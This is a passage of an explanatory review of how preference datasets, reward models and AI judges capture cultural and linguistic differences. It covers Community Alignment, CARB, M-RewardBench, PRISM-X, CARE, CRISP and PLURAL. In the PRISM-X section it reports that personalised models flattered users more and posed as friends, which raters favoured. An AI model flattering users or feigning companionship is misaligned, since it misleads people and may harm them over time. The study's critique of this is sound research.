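Deliberately varying the responses also has drawbacks. Like any change to the candidate set, it can alter a pooled reward model's ranking even if nobody's opinion has changed. A model asked for diverse values may also exaggerate them, and raters might reject a preachy religious answer when they would have welcomed a brief mention of prayer.

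### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries during 2025. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The first candidate set in each conversation contains three deliberately diverse answers and one ordinary one, and later sets contain four diverse answers. Raters explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

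For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of candidate responses, which PRISM's design did not allow for. Researchers can therefore compare different people's choices on the same prompt. They can also compare one person's choices across many prompts, because the typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

The raters are less representative than the people in the survey. All of them needed some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's auditors checked explanations written in English. Among the Indian raters, 69% were men and 82% had a degree. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Meta provides a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match target figures for each country, but Meta could not balance the subset by education.

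Meta's instructions for generating the shared prompts excluded politics, health, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own messages, but other people would not usually have judged the same answers. The dataset is therefore best suited to comparing countries on everyday requests, where the survey found them most alike. Newer preference datasets, such as PRISM-X, CARE and PLURAL, have been important mainly for training experiments.

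### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI checked its written rules against public opinion by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language. As in Community Alignment, three of the four answers were written to reflect different opinions, and the fourth was an ordinary model reply.

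OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret as approval of the document. GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it applied the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The figure is also an average over all participants and could be much lower in a country that supplied few of them. The analysis focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

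OpenAI treated the public's rankings as advice. It adopted some of the changes they suggested, postponed others and rejected a few. Its internal reviewers considered risks that people judging single answers had little reason to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

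### How well country predicts a choice

D3CODE provides the clearest estimate of how much a rater's country matters. Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, with the rest coming from other sources such as the comments themselves. Country and region together therefore explain about 8% of the consistent differences between raters, even though average ratings differed between nearly every pair of regions.

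Moral values may explain some of the individual differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on a five-point measure of concern about harm gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The estimated effect of the country's average was larger, at 0.27 points, but not statistically significant. With only 21 countries to compare, the lack of significance is weak evidence that national values matter less than personal ones.

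These percentages may not apply to choices between chatbot answers. Some people find everything more offensive than others do, which adds to the 39.5%. Such a person would mark down both answers in a preference pair, so their choice might not change. Differences between individuals and between countries could therefore be smaller in choices than in ratings.

In the Community Alignment survey, participants picked the ordinary Llama reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The difference between the United States and India is large, but by a rough estimate, country explains only 3% of the variance in whether a given choice went to that reply. Knowing a participant's country would raise the accuracy of guessing whether they had picked it from 51% to 57%.

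This estimate covers one kind of choice, averaged over 60 requests, and the effect of country could be much larger for a few of those requests. It also does not explain the difference. Indian participants may have liked the specially written answers more, or the ordinary reply may have read less naturally in Hindi.

Researchers could run a better test with Community Alignment's shared prompts. They could train one model to predict choices from the answers alone, a second from the answers and the rater's country, and a third from the answers and some of the rater's earlier choices, then test all three on raters absent from the training data. If the second model were barely more accurate than the first, giving a reward model the rater's country would help little on such prompts. If the third were much more accurate than the second, developers would learn more from a person's earlier choices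 than from their country.

Even then, country would be hard to separate from language, because the French raters all judged answers in French and the Italian raters all judged answers in Italian. India is the only one of the five countries with raters in two languages. But Zhang and colleagues assigned each Indian rater to whichever of Hindi or English they knew better, so the two groups may also differ in schooling, income and region.

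## Tests of reward models across languages and cultures

Researchers test what a reward model has learned from the human choices in preference datasets by having it score responses to prompts and counting how often its scores agree with an answer key.

Each item in a typical test has one chosen answer and one or more rejected ones. If a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.1 and three rejected answers 1.9, 0.4 and −0.6, it gets the item right because the chosen answer scored highest, however narrow the margin. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with one rejected answer and 25% with three. RewardBench, a widely used English test, has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming.

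### Tests translated from English

M-RewardBench translates RewardBench into more than 20 other languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that Google Translate produced the translations and people filtered them, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes them as professional human translations. In both accounts, the answer key comes from the English original.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, asked whether a reward model for Korean needs Korean training data. They machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each language, they compared a reward model trained on the translated pairs with one trained on the English originals. They tested both on their own translation of RewardBench. The English-trained models scored about four percentage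 points higher on average. The table shows their advantage, averaged over the two base models (the language models from which the reward models started).

| | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +6.2 |
| Italian | +6.9 | +3.6 | +1.5 | +6.3 |
| Korean | +1.3 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +12.6 |
| Chinese | −12.6 | +3.6 | +2.0 | +21.8 |

Without the reasoning category, the average advantage falls to about 1.5 points. Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on the user's language, so it is unsurprising that the ability to judge it carries over. The English-trained models did much worse in ordinary Chinese chat, where tone and manners probably matter more.

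Hong's team suggest that English training works well because it best preserves the base model's internal representations of other languages. Translation errors may also have made the other models worse, since all their training data was machine-translated. The experiment therefore compares English data with translated English data, and provides little evidence about how either would compare with preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

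Earlier in 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on summarisation and open-ended dialogue. They trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to train a language model in another. Human judges preferred the resulting model's output to that of a model without this training in up to about 70% of comparisons, and a reward model from a different language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. This is stronger evidence than a translated answer key because people judged the output, but a model without this training is easy to beat. The results show that some of what raters reward, such as relevance and fluency, is common to several languages.

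A translated test cannot detect disagreement between speakers of different languages. In the earlier example of the dinner invitation, suppose English-speaking raters preferred the long apology to the one-sentence refusal. The answer key still favours the apology after translation into Korean, whatever Korean readers would choose, so a reward model that had correctly learned a Korean preference for the short reply would get the item wrong. High scores on M-RewardBench show that a reward model can reproduce English-derived labels in other languages, which may be all a developer needs for mathematics problems.

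Tests originally written in the target language are still small. IndoPref, which *mR3* also describes, has 522 prompts written in Indonesian and 4,099 human-labelled pairs.

### CARB, a test of cultural knowledge

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB) to include questions whose answers depend on culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* describes the benchmark, which has 8,576 prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The prompts cover four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, such as the meaning of idioms. CARB treats each language as one culture, although Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and English covers both the United States and Britain.

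Each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones. For questions about knowledge and values, a strong language model wrote the chosen answer using a reference text about the culture in question. Other models wrote the rejected answers using references about other cultures, so the rejected answers to a question about China might describe American or Mexican customs.

The best reward model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and the tenth best averaged 71.0%. In a smaller comparison on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, the weakest model scored 37.1%. The highest score in any language was 85.3%, for German. The best scores for English and Arabic were 77.5% and 70.4%. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language has its own questions, and the Arabic ones may be harder.

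Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%, and values was the hardest. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, on which people in the same country often disagree. A low score there could mean that a reward model misjudges a country's values, or that the answer key allows only one correct answer to questions that divide the country.

Seven of the ten best models were generative reward models, which are general language models asked to compare the answers in writing. The others were classifiers, which output a number as OpenAI's original reward model did. The classifiers did better on the English language questions, and the CARB paper illustrates why with a question about declining a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The chosen answer ends by saying the writer would "love to join another time", while one rejected answer says "maybe I can join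 next time". The generative model scored the two almost equally. The researchers count this as a failure to notice a subtle difference, but the scores could just as well be reasonable, since both replies are polite.

The people who checked CARB's answers did not necessarily come from the cultures in question. Three students read about local customs in the source material and used machine translation for languages they did not know, while two professional translators supervised them. In samples of 200 items per culture, agreement was over 80% according to the paper's main text, but according to its appendix it was 72% on whether the chosen answers were appropriate and 81% on whether the rejected ones were wrong. CARB therefore mainly measures whether a reward model can match an answer to a reference text about a culture.

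CARB scores are still useful for predicting how well a reward model picks answers to cultural questions. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked the best. The experiment covered 20 reward models, four language models and three separate tests of cultural knowledge. The rank correlation between a reward model's CARB score and the quality of the answers it picked averaged about 0.66, compared with about 0.27 for M-RewardBench. A developer choosing a reward model for questions about local customs would learn more from CARB than from a translated general test like M-RewardBench.

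### The same content in different languages

A reward model could pass CARB by giving higher scores to answers that mention Japan or use Japanese, whether or not they describe Japanese customs correctly. The CARB paper tests for this by changing the central cultural fact in an answer, removing the name of the culture, translating the answer, or rewording it. Only the first change should affect the score much. Of the ten reward models tested, the three best performers responded most to changes in the facts, while the other seven responded more to the superficial changes.

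A related test kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answer into all ten languages. Scores for the same content changed with the language of the answer, and the size of the change depended on the reward model and the language of the prompt. Two of the reward models favoured English answers. Part of this sensitivity is reasonable, since someone who asks a question in Spanish has good reason to rate a German reply lower.

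Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the prompt and the answer together. They scored the same material in 23 languages with four reward models and four general language models, and all eight gave significantly different scores to different languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to receive the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages that appear less on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

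The usual tests miss this effect because they compare answers in the same language. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same fixed cut-off score for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. An answer that accepted a loaded question about free speech uncritically scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. A safety filter with a cut-off between those scores would have blocked only the English version.

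The effect on RLHF depends on whether the language model can change languages. Adding the same number of points to every Hindi answer does not change which Hindi answers training favours. But if the language model can reply to a prompt in either Hindi or English, the extra points reward it for using Hindi regardless of what the user wants.

Why less common languages score higher is unclear. Zhou's team found that scores tended to rise when the text was harder for the underlying language model to predict, so uncertainty may raise reward model scores. But language still predicted the score after they adjusted for this difficulty. Whatever the cause, an average score of 4 for Hindi answers and 3.5 for French ones is not evidence that Hindi speakers get better answers.

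### Values inherited from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the values a reward model favours depend on its base model's pretraining, the initial training on text. The study compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions with no answer key, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They looked up the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did, in each case by about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words scored well with both groups of models, but agency words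 appeared among the ten highest-scoring replies only for the Llama-based models.

One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based one gave them to versions of "Freedom". Differences between raters cannot explain this contrast, which was already present in the base models' word probabilities before any training to follow instructions.

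Christian's team then trained their own reward models, changing only the base model and the preference data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. Even then, a gap remained between both versions and one built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned further towards communion than the Gemma version did.

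So two companies could hire the same raters in Manila, ask them the same questions and still end up with reward models that favour different values. Recruiting a more representative group would not remove this influence, though a large amount of data from that group might. The influence is likely to be strongest for populations with little preference data. IndoPref, for example, has 4,099 pairs, while the smallest training set in these experiments had 13,000.

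The experiments show that some of the norms in a reward model come from what its base model learned before any rater made a choice. They do not show that one model reflects American values and another Chinese ones, because the study compares families of AI models. Meta and Google are both American companies, and nobody has traced the difference to particular texts. One-word replies are also much simpler than the advice people ask chatbots for.

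### Benchmark rank and stereotypes

A high score on a general test is a poor guide to whether a reward model favours stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots that were trained directly on preference pairs and can also score answers. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short English context and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

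Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes, the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the opposite in either category.

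An overall bias score can hide opposite biases in different categories. Skywork-8B chose the stereotypical continuation 51% of the time overall, which looks almost perfectly balanced. But it chose the stereotype about 64% of the time for gender and 58% for occupation, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion.

A model can also look unbiased on one test of gender and biased on another. WinoGender compares sentences that differ only in whether they use a male, female or neutral pronoun, and ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between the male and female versions. On StereoSet, however, it chose the gender stereotype about two thirds of the time, more often than any of the other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail.

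Some apparent moral failures came from the wording of the test. On a set of everyday moral questions, one of the highest-ranked reward models picked the acceptable action 39% of the time under the standard prompt, worse than guessing. When the prompt stated the task explicitly, it did so 99.6% of the time. A clumsy translation could similarly make a reward model seem to reward different values in another language.

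The correlations for race and religion also come mostly from differences between families of base models and almost disappear within a family. This fits the evidence that values come partly from pretraining, though newer families may also have been trained on better preference data. All the material was in English and reflects the assumptions of the people who compiled it. A model that avoids the racial stereotypes in StereoSet may still repeat stereotypes about caste in India or about northerners and southerners in Nigeria.

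### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, because hiring people in many countries is slow and expensive. Developers also use these grades for training. *Jury Duty* (2026) points out that the grading model's cultural leaning can therefore pass into both the next model and the leaderboard that ranks it.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an audit of chatbots' advice, illustrates the problem for measurement. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether to see a therapist against the family's wishes. It varied the language and the user's stated country, and collected 840 responses covering ten countries. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each response from 1 (strongly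 collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

The audit concludes that all three chatbots give individualist advice even to users from collectivist societies. But the two judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.575, so one judge's ratings account for about a third of the variance in the other's, and no human raters checked the scores. Even better agreement would not have ruled out a shared bias. If both judges rated advice to see a therapist as balanced, but readers in Lagos found it individualist, the judges would agree and still be wrong about how the advice seems in Lagos.

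The judges also knew the user's country. Their average rating was 4.23 for advice to American users who wrote in English without naming a country, and 3.71 for advice to users who wrote in English and said they were from one of the other nine countries. The chatbots may have adapted their advice to the country, or the judges may have rated similar advice differently because they knew the country. Showing the judges identical advice with different country labels would separate these explanations.

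Ten dilemmas, even with 840 responses, are also too few to represent the advice people seek. The audit compares its ratings with the World Values Survey, but the survey figures it reports are inconsistent. The figure for Indian attitudes to women's careers is 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the appendix, so the size of the reported gap between chatbots and local values is unreliable. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges the small set of prompts and the possibility that the judges share the chatbots' bias.

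Comparisons with native speakers show more clearly what judges miss. *JuICE* (2026) recruited 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh to mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot responses. Some errors were factual, but many were subtler. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals.

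Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the best overall result, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were confirmed errors. AI models first noticed some of these errors, and people then confirmed them. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had noticed themselves. Americans also found many cultural errors in English responses about the United States, so such errors are not limited to countries with less text online.

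Judges can also be too generous. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 responses and gave higher average scores than the human annotator on every measure. This fits the pattern of higher scores for less common languages, although a single annotator may have been unusually strict. In *MENLO* (2025), which covered 47 languages, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues found that judges did better when they compared two answers and followed a detailed marking guide, but were still worse than human annotators at recognising native-like quality.

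A judge can also apply a test that omits locally important issues. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, tested 13 language models for political bias, first without naming the user's country and then naming one. The first version mostly detected leanings on the American divide between conservatives and progressives. The tests that named non-Western countries revealed biases on religious and colonial questions instead. A model that passed the first version could therefore have strong biases that the test did not measure.

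### Who decides the correct answer

Every accuracy score depends on an answer key, and the keys in these tests have quite different sources:

| Test | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | Labels from the English original |
| CARB | Reference texts and language models, with checks by students |
| StereoSet | The dataset's labels for what counts as a stereotype |
| JuICE | Native speakers, who had to agree on each error |

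An answer key from native speakers is the most relevant one for judging whether a reward model suits them, but it still leaves out disagreement among those speakers. JuICE kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was an error. This makes the remaining error labels more reliable, but it would exclude a phrase that offends readers in one region or social class and seems normal to others.

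When a test accepts only one correct answer per question, a reward model with a perfect score can agree with the majority more consistently than local people do. If 70% of people in a country prefer the answer marked correct on each question, a typical resident would score 70%. A reward model that scored 100% would have learned the majority view but not the views of the other 30%.

A test could avoid this by recording how many people chose each answer. Suppose 55% of Korean raters prefer answer A, and one reward model predicts 95% while another predicts 55%. Both would be marked correct in an ordinary test because both favor A. But the average error, measured by the negative logarithm used to train reward models, is 1.38 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Community Alignment's shared prompts could supply these counts, though ten or so raters spread over several countries would give only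 a rough estimate for each country. With enough raters per country, the test could show whose preferences a reward model predicts well, but developers would still have to decide whose preferences it should follow.

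## Training experiments that change whose preferences are used

A developer who has decided whose preferences a model should follow still needs to know whether training on them has the intended effect. Comparing finished models is a poor way to find out, because they usually differ in much more than their raters. Training experiments can isolate the effect by changing only the preference data. Even then, a model may score better because it adopted a population's values, learned facts about its culture, or simply became better at writing and following instructions. The choice of baseline determines which of these explanations an experiment can rule out.

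### Before and after alignment

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), an early study, compared nine existing models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. Some were base models, some had been trained to imitate example answers, and some had then been trained on preferences as well.

In one test, models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models guessed only 5% to 8% of the words. Imitation training raised the accuracy of one Mistral model by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. Preference training had much less effect than imitation training.

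Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers mostly aimed to build English assistants. One imitation dataset was 13% non-English, which probably explains much of the improvement. It had only 71 Bengali examples, and all four final chat models got worse at answering questions in Bengali. These results concern language ability and provide little evidence about values.

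The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. Afterwards it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the models moved towards American opinion relative to Nigerian, Chinese and Jordanian opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion.

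Ryan and colleagues' results show that alignment, as developers practised it then, moved models towards American opinion, but they do not show whose judgments were responsible. GPT-4, rather than American raters, supplied the preference judgments for three of the four chat models. Only Llama 2's chat version learned from human preferences, and Meta did not release the intermediate version needed to separate the effect of those preferences from that of imitation. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test individual changes to the training.

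A chatbot may also not pick up the bias of the reward model used to train it. One of the reward models, Starling, scored answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.85 with Americans' ratings of them in a 2023 Gallup poll. Yet the chatbot trained with it ranked countries much as other Mistral models did, perhaps because few of its training prompts asked for opinions about countries.

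### Changing the raters' country

With PRISM, researchers can train the same model on different countries' choices. One small experiment used it to test whether raters' nationality influences a model through neutral conversations. The experiment trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, one each on choices from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 preference pairs per country. The pairs came only from PRISM's unguided conversations, in which participants were not asked to discuss values or controversies.

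None of the four copies was reliably closer to its own country's survey answers than to the other three countries'. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that their answers came mostly from the base model. Three of 22 style features, including the number of colons, differed reliably between the American and British copies, compared with about one expected by chance. A classifier using all 22 features identified the right copy 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied. The model and datasets were small, so a larger experiment might still find leakage.

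*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* used PRISM to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Its method begins with a "global" reward model trained on general preference data. It removes the pairs on which the global model clearly agrees with the country's rater, then weights the rest:

weight = e^((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), up to a maximum of 1

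The scores r come from the global model, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair counts 37% as much if the global model scores the rater's chosen answer one point below the rejected one, and 5% as much if the gap is three points. The reasoning is that small disagreements are more likely to reflect subtle cultural differences, and large ones are more likely to be mistakes. But if a country strongly favours something that most other people dislike, the rule gives that preference almost no weight.

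The comparison was ordinary training on all of the country's pairs. Mexico had the largest gain, with accuracy rising from 60.9% to 67.7%. The reported percentages imply about 122 Mexican test pairs, so the gain is roughly eight pairs. Across the seven countries, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.7%, or to 63.4% with adjusted settings. When the researchers started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, the best version of the method averaged 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training and 62.6% with no country data.

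Some disagreements that the method treats as cultural are probably errors by the global model. In one example, someone in Canada asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. The rater preferred a normal reply, but the global model gave a much higher rating to one that began "I am 58", as if the chatbot were the person asking. A stronger reward model should make fewer such errors, which could explain why the method helped Tülu 3 so little.

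The trained reward models also matched national survey answers more closely, with average similarity rising from 83% to 90%. But this test covered only four countries, chosen because the method had worked best there, and the score for Australia fell slightly. The study also did not test how well the model trained on Mexican choices predicted Chilean ones, so its gains may come from learning what PRISM's participants generally like.

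### Individual and pooled preferences

If preferences differ mostly between individuals, a developer might do better to train on each person's choices than on each country's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting PRISM's participants back after two years. In the new experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which:

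- the ordinary model, as released by Meta
- a version trained on all PRISM participants' choices, pooled together
- a version trained on the same choices that also learned a short code for each person, which it used when talking to them
- a version with no extra training that received a written description of the person

After seeing one answer from each version, participants chose the individually trained version 32% of the time, the pooled version 28%, the ordinary model 22% and the version with a written description 18%. After longer conversations, they rated the individual version 5.8 points above the ordinary model on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, about three quarters of the individual version's gain.

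This result does not show that people mostly want the same thing. PRISM collected only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn an individual's tastes. An average over all participants could also hide larger benefits for people with unusual tastes. The experiment did not include a version trained on ratings from a single country, so it cannot show whether the diversity of PRISM's participants contributed to the gain.

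Much of the improvement seems to come from style. Both trained versions wrote first answers averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and the odds that a participant would choose an answer rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled version's advantage, but the individual version kept a significant one. The trained versions also gave more specific answers, flattered users more and acted more like a friend. Participants favored all three traits, but Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and false companionship could harm people over time.

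### Native speakers and cultural knowledge

PRISM's participants judged answers to whatever they chose to ask, in English, while the native speakers in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) worked in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and judged answers to questions about culture. The dataset has 3,490 questions, some from existing collections and some written by native speakers studying abroad, who drew on online discussions of culture shock. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated answers from nine language models on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and used these pairs to train four smaller models with direct preference optimization.

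They compared the results with the untrained models and with models trained on generic preference data, a translated version of UltraFeedback in which an AI model had judged the answers. The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 test questions per culture.

| Model and language | Untrained | Generic pairs | Native speakers' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
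| Qwen 2.5, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Gemma 2, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen 2.5, Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Llama 3.1, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Mistral, Arabic | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

Native speakers' judgments clearly helped in Chinese, where generic pairs produced only about a sixth of the average gain. In Arabic, generic pairs produced about three quarters of the average gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on Arab raters. CARE also had fewer than half as many Arabic training questions as Chinese ones.

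The gains depended on the base model, but did not consistently rise with its starting scores. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural knowledge benefit more from this training, and Mistral, which started with the lowest scores, did gain least. But Llama gained the most in all three languages, although it started well behind Gemma and Qwen.

For Japanese, further pretraining on Japanese text raised scores much more than preference pairs did. Llama scored 2.63 without either, 3.11 with CARE's preference pairs, and 5.69 after another team trained it further on Japanese text and instructions. Adding the preference pairs to that team's version raised its score to 6.01. A developer who wants better answers about Japan would therefore gain more from Japanese text than from a few hundred Japanese preference pairs.

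The test measures knowledge at least as much as values. It includes questions about proverbs, cultural items such as foods and places, and social norms. Native annotators could immediately answer 93% of the Japanese questions about everyday life but only 17% of those about cultural items. A model that outscores most Japanese people on such questions has learned facts about Japan, which is useful but different from sharing Japanese preferences.

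GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with human-written references. Its grades correlated at 0.93 with native annotators' ratings, so they probably reflect how those annotators would have rated the answers. The annotators had rated answers from nine models, including GPT-4o itself and some much smaller ones, so many of the training pairs probably contrasted a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Training on these pairs could have improved the general quality of answers as well as their cultural fit.

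### Preferences built from written norms

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, took about 1,600 statements of cultural norms from existing collections and had language models turn them into questions about social situations. In one, colleagues in Germany give a departing worker a gift, and the worker has to decide what to do with it. The question does not mention the norm, which is to open the gift straight away. Several language models answered each question, and an AI judge that could see the norm scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers used these scores to make preference pairs, then trained two small reward models on the pairs, each covering 19 cultures.

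In a test of the CRISP reward models, a language model wrote 16 answers to each new question and a reward model picked one. Random picks averaged 3.60 out of 5. The larger CRISP model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 3.92, and the smaller one, with 0.6 billion, averaged 3.87. The best general reward model, with 70 billion, averaged 3.83. The judge that graded this test seems to be the same one that scored the training data, which would give the CRISP models an advantage. On another benchmark with its own scoring method, the larger CRISP model scored 60.2 and random picks scored 56.9, while all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random.

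CRISP also controls for language quality better than the other experiments. For some situations, the researchers prepared three answers of similar length, style and fluency. One followed the norm, one left out the crucial action, and one recommended the opposite. In the German example, the third answer warmly thanks everyone and suggests opening the gift later in private. General reward models preferred this polite answer, while CRISP preferred the one that followed the norm. Across the set, CRISP distinguished appropriate answers from their opposites more reliably than the general models.

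Its advantage therefore probably comes from more than polish. The reward model has learned to apply written norms to new situations, which is closer to cultural knowledge than to personal preference. The experiment did not test whether most Germans would choose the same answer.

### Preferences built from survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) derives preference data from people's answers about their own values in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only questions about how people ought to live, such as how important family and work should be. Language models used each respondent's answers and demographic details to write realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the answers and one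 that did not. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English.

Researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give everyone the same bonus or reward the best performers. An AI judge scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers measured how far the average scores were from national scores in an earlier study of middle managers. This error fell by 15.7% for Japan and by up to 27.7% for India.

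The 27.7% improvement is relative to the same model before training, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement on strong baselines. Without training, giving the model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%. The researchers also ran a fairer test for India, using a second synthetic dataset of the same size based on invented personas instead of survey answers. The persona data reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey data by 18.1%, so the survey answers seem to contribute something that generic synthetic data lacks.

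Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, 176 in total, then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Against the untrained model, they chose the PLURAL version 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Meta's Community Alignment data, they chose it 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The combined figure of 57% was not significant.

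Evaluators chose the answer more typical of values in their country, and did not say which one they would rather receive. An answer that exaggerates family duty might seem typically Indian to someone who would find it annoying as advice. The researchers picked 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the figures probably overstate how often users would notice a difference.

The five trained models remained much more alike than the countries they were supposed to represent, and preserved only about 18% of the variation between those countries. Part of the reduction in error may therefore come from all five models moving away from the ordinary Llama's style of advice in the same way. Testing the Indian model against Japan's scores would show how much of the improvement is specific to India.

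### Whether synthetic pairs are a human signal

The survey answers behind PLURAL are a human signal, because people gave them and developers can train on them. The preference pairs are harder to classify, because no respondent saw the two replies or chose between them. Suppose a woman in Brazil answers in the survey that family is very important and work is fairly important. A language model might write a request for advice from someone whose promotion would mean moving away from elderly parents, and mark "stay near your parents" as the preferred reply. But the woman might well have advised taking the job and visiting often. Her survey answers don't show which reply she would prefer, so the language model has to guess, and it may rely on stereotypes about people of her age, sex and country.

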